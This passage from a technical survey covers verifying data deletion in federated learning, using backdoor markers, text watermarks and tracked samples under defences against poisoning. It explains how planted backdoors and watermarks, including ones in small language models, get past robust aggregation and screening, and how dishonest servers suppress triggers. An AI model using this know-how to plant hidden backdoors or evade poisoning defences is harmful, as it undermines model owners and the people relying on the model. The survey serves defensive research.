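Inspecting the final model will not reveal a backdoor that someone has already erased. Song and colleagues expect defenders to need continuous monitoring and logs instead. A federation could also keep one sealed copy of the model from the marking period, even if participants delete theirs. That copy would still contain the leaver's influence, so an independent party should hold it for a fixed time. The federation would also need a legal basis for keeping it.

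### Checks before granting a deletion request

A server can examine a request before it releases the new model. The legal deadline for erasure still applies while it does so.

- *Does the request cover all of the participant's data?* BadFU works only if some of the attacker's data, or an accomplice's, stays in training. Partial requests are often legitimate, as when a hospital removes one patient, so they call for closer examination and not refusal.
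- *Was the data ever in the training set?* In 2025, Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *FedMUA*, presented an attack that asks for the deletion of manipulated features, so that the model forgets more than it should. It can change the prediction for one chosen person, for example by lowering a bank customer's credit rating, and it succeeded up to 80% of the time with only 0.3% malicious requests. If participants file a cryptographic hash of each record before training, the server can reject records that do not match. This would not stop BadFU, because its deleted data really was in training.
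- *Is the unlearning update unusually large?* Chen and colleagues found that malicious participants sent much larger updates than others in the early rounds, and they propose that the server shrink such updates. BadFU relies on ordinary training, so this check would probably miss it.
- *Does the data look normal?* *BadFU* suggests comparing the data in the request with ordinary training data. A federated server has neither, so the participant would have to show someone the records it wants erased. An independent auditor who looks at a sample may be an acceptable compromise, and a patch repeated across many pictures would be easy to spot.
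- *What does the deletion do to a copy of the model?* The server can unlearn the data on a copy and compare it with the current model. It should test every disclosed trigger on both, measure accuracy class by class, and search both for unknown triggers. A large drop in accuracy after a small deletion is a warning sign. Finding no trigger is weak reassurance, given how Neural Cleanse performed.

*BadFU* also suggests adding random noise during unlearning to limit the effect of the deleted data. This looks less promising because one of the unlearning methods in its experiments already adds noise, and the trigger still worked 86% of the time after unlearning.

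If a partial request fails these checks, the server can retrain without any of that participant's data. This fulfils the request and removes the data that trained the trigger into the model. The federation loses any useful data the participant contributed, so the server should reserve this step for requests it has good reason to suspect.

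## Running markers alongside defences against poisoning

In a poisoning attack, a hostile participant uploads an update that damages the shared model or plants a backdoor in it. Federations can defend against this with robust aggregation, which limits the effect of outliers when combining updates. A marked update is often an outlier, so a server that is only guarding against attackers may remove an honest leaver's marker before it reaches the shared model.

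### How the median and Krum treat an outlier

An update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median sorts the participants' values and uses the middle one. With an even number of participants, it uses the midpoint of the two middle values.

Suppose ten participants update one parameter. Nine send 0.01, and the tenth, which is planting a backdoor marker, sends 1.0. The average is

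$$\frac{9 \times 0.01 + 1.0}{10} = 0.109$$

so most of the change comes from the marker. The median is 0.01, just as if the tenth participant had sent the same value as everyone else. The arithmetic is the same for an attacker's backdoor, so the marker vanishes with the attack.

Krum compares whole updates. For each update $\Delta_i$, the server adds up the squared distances to the updates most like it:

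$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $m - f - 2$ nearest updates, where $m$ is the number of participants in the round and $f$ is the number of hostile participants the defence is meant to withstand. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score. With $f = 1$ in the example, each update has seven neighbours. The nine ordinary updates score 0 and the marked one scores $7 \times 0.99^2$, or about 6.9, so Krum also gives 0.01. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

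Because real updates differ from one another, an outlier can still shift the median slightly. Suppose the nine honest values run from −0.04 to 0.04 in steps of 0.01, with a median of 0. A tenth value of 1.0 moves the median to 0.005, but so does a tenth value of 0.02 or 100. Amplifying an update therefore doesn't move the median any further, while small pushes in the same direction can add up over many rounds. This favours an attacker who trains a backdoor gradually over a leaver who plants a marker once.

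### VeriFi's results

Gao and colleagues tested three markers on CIFAR-10 under each rule, with full retraining as the unlearning method. The table shows the readings before and after unlearning:

| Marker and measure | Plain averaging | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor marker: trigger success rate | 84.8% → 0% | 6.2% → 0% | 9.8% → 0% |
| Parameter watermark: matching bits | 71.9% → 48.4% | 39.1% → 48.4% | 40.6% → 48.4% |
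| Tracked samples that the model misclassifies: loss | 12.3 → 28.1 | 14.6 → 25.7 | 12.1 → 27.1 |

Under Krum and the median, the model did not learn the backdoor marker. Before unlearning, the marker's success rate was no higher than the roughly 10% that an unmarked model gives when the test pictures include the target class.

The parameter watermark did no better. Before unlearning, 25 of its 64 bits matched under Krum and 26 under the median, while random guessing would match 32 on average. After retraining, both counts rose to 31, although removing a watermark should lower them. Gao and colleagues report absolute differences, so these increases appear only as changes of 9.4 percentage points under Krum and 7.8 under the median. A leaver who did the same could mistake noise for unlearning, and should count only changes in the expected direction.

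The tracked samples seem to hold up much better under these rules, and Gao and colleagues call them reasonably robust. But full retraining also clearly changed the model's results on the leaver's unmarked records. Without a measurement from before the marking, the rise in loss does not show that the marking survived aggregation. A test with a milder unlearning method would be more informative.

Robust aggregation could also interfere with the unlearning itself. In VeriFi's subtraction methods, a single altered update has to remove the leaver's past contribution from the model. Krum might discard that update, and the median would limit its effect. Full retraining avoids the problem because it excludes the leaver from training.

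### Confirming the marker before unlearning

After unlearning, the trigger success rate was zero under all three aggregation rules, whether the server had removed the marker or the marker had never reached the shared model. The leaver therefore has to check that the marker is present in a downloaded copy of the shared model before unlearning starts. If the trigger success rate in that copy is no higher than before marking, the test cannot work, however many queries the leaver makes.

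A weak marker can still be used. If marking raises the success rate only from 10% to 20%, the leaver can make 500 queries and treat 72 or more hits as evidence that the data are still there. If the queries are independent, the false alarm rate is about 0.1% and the miss rate is about 0.05%.

If the marker has failed, the leaver may try to train it harder or amplify it, but under robust aggregation this is likely to make the update stand out even more. It would be better for the federation to publish its aggregation rule, so that participants know in advance whether a backdoor marker could work.

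### The survival dilemma

A marker is useful in a defended federation only if it survives robust aggregation. The server combines updates without information about their purpose, so if a backdoor planted for verification gets through, a malicious one planted in the same way would too. A departing client's working marker is therefore a warning to the operator about the federation's defences.

If a defence blocks a marker, that is little reassurance that it will block an attack, because an attacker can put more effort into avoiding it. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-100 model across 20 participants with very uneven data. Four were hostile, and everyone took part in all 100 rounds. The defence Multi-Krum stopped the amplified backdoor, which worked only 0.4% of the time, but five other attacks still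 worked 94% to 99% of the time. Multi-Krum also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 53% to 44%.

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness with a single attacker. On CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data, Multi-Krum caught 93.5% of the updates carrying a plain backdoor, but also rejected 34% of the honest ones. When the attacker used a fainter trigger and a lower learning rate, Multi-Krum caught only 5.5% to 8% of the backdoored updates.

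Robust aggregation can therefore remove the marker of a leaver who follows VeriFi's instructions but let through a backdoor that an attacker has carefully hidden. The experiments are not directly comparable, since VeriFi's leaver planted its marker once and these attackers kept returning. Even so, a defence strong enough to break honest leavers' markers may not stop attackers.

The dilemma is less severe for weak markers. A trigger that works 20% of the time may be enough for a statistical test but is of limited use to an attacker who needs one particular input to succeed and cannot retry.

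### Text watermarks as a test of the dilemma

A text watermark is a marker without a trigger. While a language model generates text, a secret key makes it slightly favour certain words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it statistically. A second model trained on this text picks up some of the same bias, an effect called radioactivity. The key holder can then test whether the second model was trained on the text. The test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a signal at least this strong if the model had not been trained on it.

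In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) had 30 participants fine-tune small language models, two of them on watermarked text. With plain averaging, the watermark was clearly detectable, with p-values from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻²⁴. The server then switched to RandEigen, a strong form of robust aggregation that repeatedly filters out the updates that deviate most from the rest. The p-values rose to between 0.23 and 0.61, which is no evidence of a watermark.

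Adding more watermarked participants did not solve the problem. When nine of the 30 participants used the watermark, the p-value was 10⁻¹⁴ under averaging but 0.73 under RandEigen. A stronger watermark did not help either, because it made the updates easier to filter out. Differences between the updates from human-written and machine-generated text also helped the filter, but the watermark was lost even when every participant used machine-generated text.

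About half of the participants that RandEigen filtered out had no watermark, yet the finished model was hardly worse. So a server could remove many honest contributions without the loss showing in the model's overall performance. The experiments covered one family of models, one robust aggregation rule and evenly distributed data.

A year later, the same three researchers reported a watermark that survives. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, present CamoMark, which keeps the watermarked updates close to ordinary ones. Again, two of 30 participants used watermarked text, but each had its own key and ran its own test. The table compares p-values for an ordinary watermark and CamoMark:

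| Model | Training text | Ordinary watermark, averaging | Ordinary watermark, RandEigen | CamoMark, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (410 million parameters) | Instructions and answers | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.017 |
| Qwen (600 million) | Instructions and answers | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.39 | 0.018 |
| LLaMA (1 billion) | Instructions and answers | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.82 | 0.004 |
| Pythia | Web pages | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.84 | 0.039 |
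| Qwen | Web pages | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.41 | 0.019 |
| LLaMA | Web pages | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.51 | 0.046 |

CamoMark's results are all below the usual threshold of 0.05, but some only slightly. Each is the median of two participants' results, which is their midpoint, so one of the two may have missed the threshold.

Pooling the participants' keys usually gave much stronger evidence. With four of the 30 participants using the watermark, the p-value for Qwen fell to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The exception was Pythia with three participants, where the p-value was 0.10 and the test failed. CamoMark also survived a defence built on Multi-Krum when participants held different kinds of text. The signal was strongest where the data were most uneven, because ordinary updates then vary more and a watermarked update stands out less.

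These results show that a watermark can survive strong robust aggregation, but they do not show that it can verify unlearning, because neither study tested data deletion. If a leaver's p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.3 after unlearning, that would be weak evidence that the server had removed the leaver's contribution. CamoMark is also designed to persist, and it often remained detectable after further fine-tuning, pruning and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). A leaver needs a marker that disappears when the server removes the leaver's contribution, and it is not known whether CamoMark would.

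A text watermark is less dangerous than a trigger because it slightly changes which words the model prefers, without giving its owner a secret phrase that forces a chosen answer. It also did little damage to the models, raising their perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) by at most 1.6%.

How CamoMark survives is more worrying than the watermark itself, because it shows that two participants out of 30 can influence a model despite RandEigen. A hostile backdoor might be harder to hide this way, since it has to change particular answers, while a watermark can build up from tiny preferences across thousands of words. Huang and colleagues did not test this. The misuses they discuss are servers stripping out watermarks and people making false ownership claims.

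### Screening each participant's model

The server can also test each uploaded model for signs of a backdoor and reject suspicious ones, instead of limiting every outlier. SURA, which Kim and colleagues propose, needs only ten clean, labelled pictures. The server trains a copy of each participant's model in reverse on these pictures for 12 steps, much as Sanitizer does in its first step, and measures how far the error rises. It rejects models whose error rises unusually far compared with the others in the round.

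In the CIFAR-100 federation where Multi-Krum failed, SURA reduced the average success rate of the six attacks to 0.5%. It rejected 95.2% of the hostile updates and 1.65% of the honest ones, and each round took about 16% longer than with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, with a different network and SURA's settings unchanged, the attacks still succeeded 26% of the time on average. An attacker who knew the ten pictures could reach a success rate of 95%.

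Kim and colleagues did not test honest markers, but SURA would probably reject them. One of the six attacks used a simple patch trigger like VeriFi's, and SURA reduced that attack's success rate to 0.4%. Those attackers altered half of their data, compared with 30% for VeriFi's leaver on CIFAR-10, so an honest marker might be somewhat harder to detect. If SURA rejected the marker, the leaver would lose its whole update for that round, including anything useful from its ordinary data.

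Coward, the method of Li and colleagues, relies on backdoors interfering with one another. Planting a second backdoor with a different label tends to erase the first, while ordinary training weakens it much less. The server therefore plants its own backdoor before it sends out the model, using unrelated pictures such as handwritten characters. When clients return their models, the server tests each one on pictures with its trigger and excludes any model that gives the server's label for fewer than 5% of them.

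On CIFAR-10, Coward caught 99% of plain backdoor updates and wrongly excluded 4% to 10% of honest ones, depending on how uneven the data were. It also caught at least 94.5% of the stealthier backdoor updates that Multi-Krum mostly missed.

An honest leaver's marker would probably erase the server's backdoor just as an attacker's would, so Coward would exclude it. A marker with the same label as the server's might pass, because backdoors with the same label tend to reinforce each other. But the server plants its backdoor again in every round, which could keep the leaver's trigger working after a proper deletion and lead the leaver to wrongly accuse the server. If a marker with a different label did get through, the server's repeated planting could weaken it, and the leaver might mistake this for unlearning. Li and colleagues tested none of these cases.

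The server could tell leavers which label to use, but an attacker posing as a leaver would learn it too. Attackers who guessed a new label every round reduced Coward's detection rate to 62.5%, although their own backdoor worked only 23% of the time in the shared model. An operator that uses Coward should also include the server's trigger in its release check, because Coward works by putting a backdoor in the model.

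### What secure aggregation hides

All of these defences require access to individual updates. Secure aggregation lets the server see only their sum, which is 1.09 in the one-parameter example. That sum could come from nine values of 0.01 and one of 1.0, or from ten values of 0.109. The server therefore cannot find the median or calculate Krum's distances, and it has no individual models to screen with SURA or Coward.

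A federation with ordinary secure aggregation therefore has to use a plain average or something close to it. Honest clients' markers can then become embedded in the global model, but so can attackers' backdoors. More elaborate cryptography can apply some robust aggregation rules without revealing the updates, but it requires more computation and communication.

Secure aggregation also limits which unlearning methods the server can use. Subtracting a departing client's individual contribution requires its past updates, and scaling or adding noise requires its current update. A server that has never seen these updates can still retrain without that client, either from scratch or from a saved model.

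### Exempting, registering or forbidding markers

An operator could exempt leavers from the defence for one round. The server would apply the robust rule to the other participants and add the leaver's update at its normal weight. With ten participants, this gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.9\,R + 0.1\,\Delta_a$$

where $R$ is the robust combination of the other nine updates and $\Delta_a$ is the leaver's update. In the one-parameter example, the result is 0.109, the same as with plain averaging, so the marker has as good a chance as in an undefended federation.

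Exempting departing participants lets an attacker bypass the defence just by announcing its departure. Limiting the size of exempt updates would hinder amplification, but not the attacks that Multi-Krum missed. The operator should allow each participant one exemption and make the departure final, so that nobody can plant a trigger and then decide to stay. An exemption also reveals to the server who is planting a marker and when, which would help a server that intended to cheat.

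The server could instead exempt only registered markers. The independent party that holds the sealed record of the trigger could test the trigger on the marked model and tell the server to accept the update. This confirms that the declared trigger works, but a participant could have planted a second one. To check for this, the independent party could train a copy of the model to ignore the declared trigger and screen the copy with SURA. A strong reaction would suggest another backdoor, though nobody appears to have tested this combination. The party would need to see the leaver's individual model, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

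The operator could also forbid backdoor markers and apply its defences to everyone, which would leave no exemption for attackers to exploit. Attackers would ignore the ban, and some of their backdoors would get past the defences. Honest clients who leave would lose one way to test whether their data had been unlearned, and would have to rely on tracked samples or cryptographic proofs instead.

Forbidding markers is the safest choice for an open federation, where the operator knows little about the participants and an attacker can rejoin under another name. An exemption is easier to justify among a few named institutions bound by contract, if the server retrains the model from scratch without the leaver's data. Retraining removes whatever the leaver planted, including any undeclared trigger, unless an accomplice who stays has planted the same one.

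## Judging a test result when someone may be cheating

When a test no longer detects a leaver's marker, the leaver may want to conclude that the marker is gone from the shared model, that their data no longer influence that model, and that nobody has kept a copy of the old one. The test directly supports only the first conclusion. The other two need separate evidence even if everyone is honest, and the server, a remaining participant or the leaver may have a reason to cheat.

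### What a vanished marker proves

Gao and colleagues found that every marker except the backdoor closely matched the leaver's ordinary records, and they take this as confirmation that unlearning the markers largely reflects unlearning the data. But they compared the two only in the six to ten rounds before and after full retraining by an honest server. Full retraining removes both marker and data, so the match is weak evidence about milder methods and no evidence about a server that deliberately removes one and keeps the other.

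*SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely reason why the backdoor is the exception. Under approximate unlearning, a model's accuracy falls much faster on examples with a trigger than on genuine ones, so the trigger can stop working while the genuine data still influence the model.

The test can also wrongly fail an honest server. When Wang and colleagues retrained models without a user's genuine samples but kept the user's separate triggered samples in the training set, the backdoor check still detected the trigger 100% of the time on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 93% of the time on face images. To avoid this error, a user who asks for only part of their data to be deleted must include the triggered samples.

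Wang and colleagues' own scheme ties the marker to the genuine data. The owner adds a faint secret pattern to its real samples without changing their labels. The server trains the model to reproduce its inputs as well as classify them, and the owner looks for the pattern in the reproductions. The check detected the pattern in 95% to 100% of samples before full retraining and in 0% to 2% afterwards. The extra task lengthened training by about 40%, and the scheme works only if the server is willing to include that task.

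Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting a finished model cannot prove that certain data played no part in its training. Each training step uses the average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can produce almost the same step, so the same model can result from training with or without the departing participant's data. They conclude that a provider can only show which procedure it followed, and that an outsider must audit that procedure.

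This objection applies less to a backdoor marker, because other people's data are very unlikely to teach a model a secret random trigger. That advantage is limited to the marked examples. If a hospital withdraws an ordinary chest X-ray, another hospital may hold a very similar one.

No marker test can detect surviving copies. Sommer and colleagues limit their method to one particular model that the provider offers, and exclude the provider's other computers and storage. Copies are a bigger problem in a federation. If the server draws 10 of 100 participants at random each round, the chance that a given participant has never downloaded the model by round 120 is about three in a million. Practically everyone will have held a version trained on the leaver's data, and the federation has to rely on contracts and deletion rules to remove those copies.

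### A server that hides the trigger

Xue and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider can alter the training data, the updates, the logs and the final model. A federated server has less power because the participants keep their data, but it still controls the shared model.

*TruVRF* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of dishonest server. A neglecting server ignores the request, a lazy one forgets only part of the data, and a deceiving one carries out the request in a distorted way. Neglect is easy to detect with a marker that worked beforehand, as the control run in *HermesHFL* showed.

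A server that does only part of the deletion is harder to catch. It could remove only the leaver's last few updates, erasing a marker planted at departure but keeping everything earlier. A yes-or-no verdict can also hide a partial deletion. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) completed different fractions of the same request and checked each result by comparing the model's internal responses before and after. For requests to remove a whole class, their check accepted 7% of the deletions that were a quarter complete, but 84% of those that were three-quarters complete.

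Sommer and colleagues tested a server that kept the data and tried to hide the triggers with Neural Cleanse. The server reconstructed a likely trigger from each user's data and briefly trained the model to ignore it. The table gives the results under their main experiment's conditions, with 30 queries and a false alarm rate of at most 0.001.

| Dataset | Trigger success, data kept, Neural Cleanse | Trigger success, data deleted, Neural Cleanse | Miss rate with Neural Cleanse |
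|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 66.6% | 10.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FEMNIST | 71.0% | 10.3% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 11.0% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ImageNet | 85.2% | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻²³ |

The defence lowered the success rate from 94–100% to 67–85%, still far above the level expected after deletion. It worked better when users had altered less of their data and worse when more users had planted triggers. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than half a point, so the server could try the defence with little harm to the model.

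These miss rates depend on a sensible cut-off, which should be based on the hit rate expected after deletion, not the rate before it. On EMNIST, the false alarm limit puts the cut-off at ten hits out of 30. A leaver who had seen the trigger work 96% of the time might expect about 29 hits from a server that kept the data, and set the cut-off at 20 to be safe. That leaver would clear the dishonest server about 42% of the time.

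Sommer and colleagues point out that a user could notice a perfect defence, because the trigger would already be failing before the deletion request. The user gets no such warning if the server waits for the request before applying the defence.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Really Unlearned?* that a provider can suppress the trigger response without unlearning anything, using fewer resources than unlearning would. Their provider did better than Sommer and colleagues' server because it did not have to guess the trigger. The user's deletion request contained the same marked samples that the user would later test. A federated server receives no samples with the request, so suppression is harder unless the server has recovered the trigger from the leaver's uploaded model.

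*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that dishonest providers can pass both backdoor tests and checks that replay the unlearning process while keeping information from the data they claim to have removed.

Zhou and colleagues take a more favourable view of planted responses, which they say connect the evidence directly to training and can be strong evidence if the assumptions behind them hold. But someone has to arrange these responses before or during training. A verifier who arrives later has no model trained without the data to compare with, and usually sees only outputs that the provider controls. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a provider that left the model's internal representations unchanged still passed output-based tests about 97% of the time. Those tests used accuracy, membership inference and differences in predictions,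 not markers.

A leaver who downloads the whole model can run it privately, so the server cannot fake individual answers. The server could still send the leaver a different model from everyone else's. Sommer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the provider cannot tell who is asking, and they suggest anonymous communication to ensure this. In VeriFi, the server can identify the leaver, who has announced its departure and downloads the model under its own name. The leaver should therefore compare a cryptographic hash of its copy with the hashes that other participants calculate from theirs.

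### Testing one sample by deleting others

Xu and colleagues designed IndirectVerify, the scheme that links pairs of samples, to resist such suppression. It works as follows:

1. *Choose a reaction sample.* The owner picks a picture that the model would normally classify correctly. This picture never enters the training data.
2. *Alter some training pictures.* The owner changes their pixels slightly and keeps the correct labels. Training on these "trigger samples" makes the model misclassify the reaction sample.
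3. *Check before deletion.* The owner confirms that the model gets the reaction sample wrong.
4. *Request deletion.* The request covers the trigger samples and does not mention the reaction sample.
5. *Check again.* If the model now gets the reaction sample right, the owner concludes that the provider has unlearned the trigger samples.

To find suitable alterations, the owner minimises

$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle \Phi, \Psi \rangle}{\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert \Psi \rVert}$$

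Here $\Phi$ is the change in the model's parameters that would teach it the wrong label for the reaction sample, and $\Psi$ is the average change that the trigger samples produce (both up to sign and step size). When $B$ is close to zero, the two changes point in nearly the same direction, so training on the trigger samples also teaches the model the wrong label for the reaction sample.

In tests on five image collections with two types of network, Xu and colleagues altered 5% of the training data. The model misclassified the reaction samples before deletion and classified them correctly after full retraining. Accuracy on other pictures barely changed. The suppression methods that defeated the backdoor test did not change the result of the reaction-sample test.

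The scheme's secrecy is less certain. Xu and colleagues argue that a provider cannot work out the reaction sample from the trigger samples, because different reaction samples lead to different trigger samples and not every set of training pictures has a matching reaction sample. Neither fact keeps the reaction sample secret, because a one-to-one link would let a provider with enough computing power search for it. The search may take too much computing power to be practical, but that does not follow from either fact.

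A federation would also have trouble supplying enough altered data. If 100 participants hold equal shares, one leaver has 1% of the data, a fifth of the share used in these experiments. Averaging would dilute its effect further, and the other participants' training might correct the misclassification without any deletion. Using several reaction samples and a control measurement would help with that. Even then, a pass shows only that the trigger samples are gone. A hostile participant could also use the same technique to make the model misclassify a picture of its choice.

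### A participant who brings back an old model

Even if a server unlearns honestly, a remaining participant can undo its work. Gao and colleagues tested an attack in which a remaining participant saves an earlier shared model and uploads it after the server has retrained without the leaver. The marker was a parameter watermark.

If the attacker had saved the model during the marking stage, the number of matching bits fell when the server retrained and rose again after the attack. A leaver who was still checking would notice the rise and reject the unlearning. If the attacker had saved the model outside the marking stage, the number did not change, and the leaver would wrongly accept the unlearning.

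A model saved before marking contains the leaver's earlier contributions but no marker. In the CIFAR-10 timetable, this applies to every version except those from the last ten rounds before unlearning. Adding the marker earlier would cover more of the old models, but if the marker is a backdoor, it would also lengthen the exposure.

Gao and colleagues admit that VeriFi detects restoration only some of the time. They suggest looking for unusually large differences between models from successive rounds, since an older model should stand out more. The server can do this best, unless secure aggregation hides the individual uploads. Limiting update size should also help, because averaging dilutes an old model unless the attacker amplifies it.

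A returning marker does not prove malice, since a participant with a poor connection might train on an outdated copy of the model and upload the result by accident.

### A leaver who makes a false accusation or stays too long

Sommer and colleagues suggest that each user plant several triggers with different labels and rely on the one with the lowest success rate. This helps avoid false accusations caused by someone else's similar trigger, since a coincidence is unlikely to affect all of them. But each additional trigger is another backdoor in the shared model, so this suits a central service better than a federation.

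False alarms are also more likely when the model has few classes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor check wrongly matched other triggers to the user's own in 43% of cases on a two-class face dataset, compared with about 1% on the ten-class CIFAR-10. Excluding the target class from the test and measuring a baseline therefore matter most for two-class models, such as one that classifies scans as healthy or diseased.

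A dishonest leaver could invent a high success rate. It could also search the new model for a pattern that forces a chosen label, then present that pattern as its marker. The sealed record of the trigger prevents both if the leaver deposits it before unlearning starts and the record's holder repeats the test on the same model.

The record does not help against an accomplice who stays in the federation and keeps planting the same trigger. Before blaming the server, an investigator should test the disclosed trigger on the remaining participants' individual models, if the server has kept them.

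Ending the checking period early stops a leaver from collecting improved models without contributing to them, but makes a later restoration harder to notice. The federation could let the leaver download the model only once after unlearning, then have the holder of the sealed record repeat the test for an agreed number of rounds to check whether the marker has returned.

### What each reading supports

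These readings assume that the leaver measured the marker before planting it, just before unlearning, and after unlearning. The leaver should also have confirmed that other participants received the same model.

| Reading | Example | What one can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never present: the rate before unlearning is no higher than before marking | 6.2% under Krum in Gao and colleagues' test | Nothing about unlearning, whatever the later reading | Whether averaging, an honest defence or a dishonest server removed the marker |
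| Gone: the rate falls to the level of an unmarked model | 90% to zero in *HermesHFL* | The model no longer responds to the marker. If the fall was much faster than natural fading, the server probably acted | Whether the server unlearned the data or only suppressed the response, whether unmarked data still have influence, and whether old copies survive |
| Partly gone: the rate falls but stays above that level | 84.8% to about 30% on CIFAR-10, with or without subtraction | A backdoor that someone could use is still in the model. The reading alone does not show what the server did | Whether the fall came from partial deletion, suppression or later training by others |
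| Unchanged: the rate stays near its earlier level | 91% in the *HermesHFL* control run | Marked data very probably still influence the model | Whether the request covered the marked data, and whether someone else planted the same trigger |
| Returned: the rate falls, then rises again | Gao and colleagues' restoration of a model from the marking stage | The current model responds to the marker again, so the earlier pass no longer applies to it | Whether the cause was an attack, an outdated upload, an accomplice or the server |

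## Choosing between markers, tracked samples and cryptographic proofs

A leaver that does not want to plant a trigger can track how the shared model handles some of its own hard records, or ask for cryptographic evidence that the server carried out the unlearning step. Tracked samples bring no outside data into the federation, but VeriFi's versions still change the model. Cryptographic checks can avoid changing the model, but they verify only the server's calculation, not whether the leaver's data still influences the model.

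### Forgettable samples

Gao and colleagues base both of VeriFi's tracked-sample methods on records that are hard for the model. An easy record, such as a neatly written 1, resembles many of other participants' records, so the model does well on it with or without the departing participant's data. A hard record is more likely to be unusual, so the model's results on it should depend more on that participant's data.

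A forgettable sample is a record on which the model's loss keeps rising and falling during training. The leaver uses these samples as follows:

1. *Score.* It notes the loss on each of its records over $R$ rounds and calculates the variance, $v_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}(\ell_{i,r}-\bar{\ell}_i)^2$, where $\ell_{i,r}$ is the loss on record $i$ in round $r$ and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the average.
2. *Select.* It keeps the tenth of its records with the highest variance, which on CIFAR-10 means 50 pictures.
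3. *Fine-tune.* It trains its local copy until the loss on these records is steady. The labels stay correct.
4. *Upload.* It sends the result to the server, and the shared model's loss on the records should become steadier too.
5. *Check.* After unlearning, the loss should start to swing again.

For example, a picture with losses of 0.2, 1.8, 0.3 and 1.7 has a variance of 0.565. Another with losses of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 has the same average but a variance of only 0.005, so the leaver would choose the first picture. Measuring the variance takes several rounds, so the leaver has to keep downloading new models for a while after unlearning.

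### Erroneous samples

Erroneous samples are records that the model gets wrong. Here the leaver changes labels:

1. *Find the worst records.* It takes the tenth of its data with the highest loss.
2. *Keep one class.* It keeps only the most common class among them. In Gao and colleagues' example with handwritten digits, these were 7s.
3. *Relabel.* It gives them the label that its local model most often predicts for them, in this case 2.
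4. *Fine-tune.* It trains its local copy on the relabelled records and the rest of its data, which lowers the loss on the markers.
5. *Upload and check.* It sends the marked update to the server. Once the server has unlearned, the loss on the markers should rise again.

An unlearned model may still misclassify these 7s as 2s, as it did before the marking. Loss is therefore more useful than accuracy, because it also reflects how much probability the model assigns to the wrong answer.

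The method needs very little data. A participant with 64 skin-lesion pictures would relabel at most six of them. Gao and colleagues report that erroneous samples worked on all seven datasets, including the four where they could not plant a backdoor marker.

### VeriFi's ranking and its costs

The table lists the five markers in Gao and colleagues' final order. The costs are for CIFAR-10.

| Marker | Main result | Time (seconds) | Storage (KB) | Change in final accuracy (points) |
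|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous samples | Separated the four stronger unlearning methods from the three subtraction methods on every dataset | 99.6 | 4 | −2.82 |
| Forgettable samples | Did not clearly detect scaling or retraining from a breakpoint on handwritten digits | 10.3 | 4 | −2.73 |
| Parameter watermark | Did not detect noise | 90.2 | 12 | −1.64 |
| Boundary fingerprint | Detected only full retraining and noise | 142.1 | 1,233 | −1.54 |
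| Backdoor marker | Did not take on the four datasets with large pictures | 263.5 | 4 | −0.53 |

This order reflects more than verifying power. Gao and colleagues put the three invasive markers at the bottom because of their security risks. The boundary fingerprint ranked last in its ability to detect unlearning, behind the backdoor.

The case for erroneous samples is also partly circular. Gao and colleagues expected a good marker to show that scaling, their own unlearning method, works better than the subtraction methods. They then used the results from erroneous samples as evidence that scaling works well. But scaling mostly restores a model from before the marking, so almost any marker added late should weaken, whether or not the leaver's earlier contributions are gone.

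### How non-invasive the tracked samples are

Both tracked-sample methods fail to meet Gao and colleagues' definition of non-invasive. In each, the departing participant fine-tunes its copy of the model on selected records (for 100 passes on CIFAR-10) and uploads the result for everyone to use.

The two methods also reduced accuracy the most. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, a loss of 2.82 points means 282 more mistakes, compared with 53 for the backdoor marker. Gao and colleagues call all these losses tolerable and do not explain why the tracked samples did worst. Long training on a few unusual pictures may have made the model worse on ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small difference between the two methods means little, but both lost about five times as much accuracy as the backdoor.

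Erroneous samples carry a further risk because the leaver deliberately teaches the model a mistake. In a skin-cancer federation, the hardest records might be melanomas that the model takes for benign growths, and marking them would train it to keep misclassifying them. If unlearning fails, the mistake may remain. A hostile participant could also use the method as cover for teaching the model a mistake of its choice. The harm should be narrower than with a backdoor, since nobody can trigger the mistake in whatever picture they choose, but it can affect patients even without an attacker.

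Forgettable samples avoid this problem because their labels stay correct. They are the safer of VeriFi's two methods for a medical federation, even though they rank slightly lower. Both tracked-sample methods also work under secure aggregation, because the leaver does all the marking and checking on its own machine.

### TruVRF's test without planting

*TruVRF* (2025 journal version) plants nothing. A verifier trains a copy of the model a little further on chosen data and adds up how far the parameters move:

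$$MS = \sum_j \left|\frac{\theta_j - \theta'_j}{\alpha}\right|$$

Here $\theta_j$ and $\theta'_j$ are a parameter before and after the extra training, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A model moves less on data it has already learned. The result, called model sensitivity, supports three tests:

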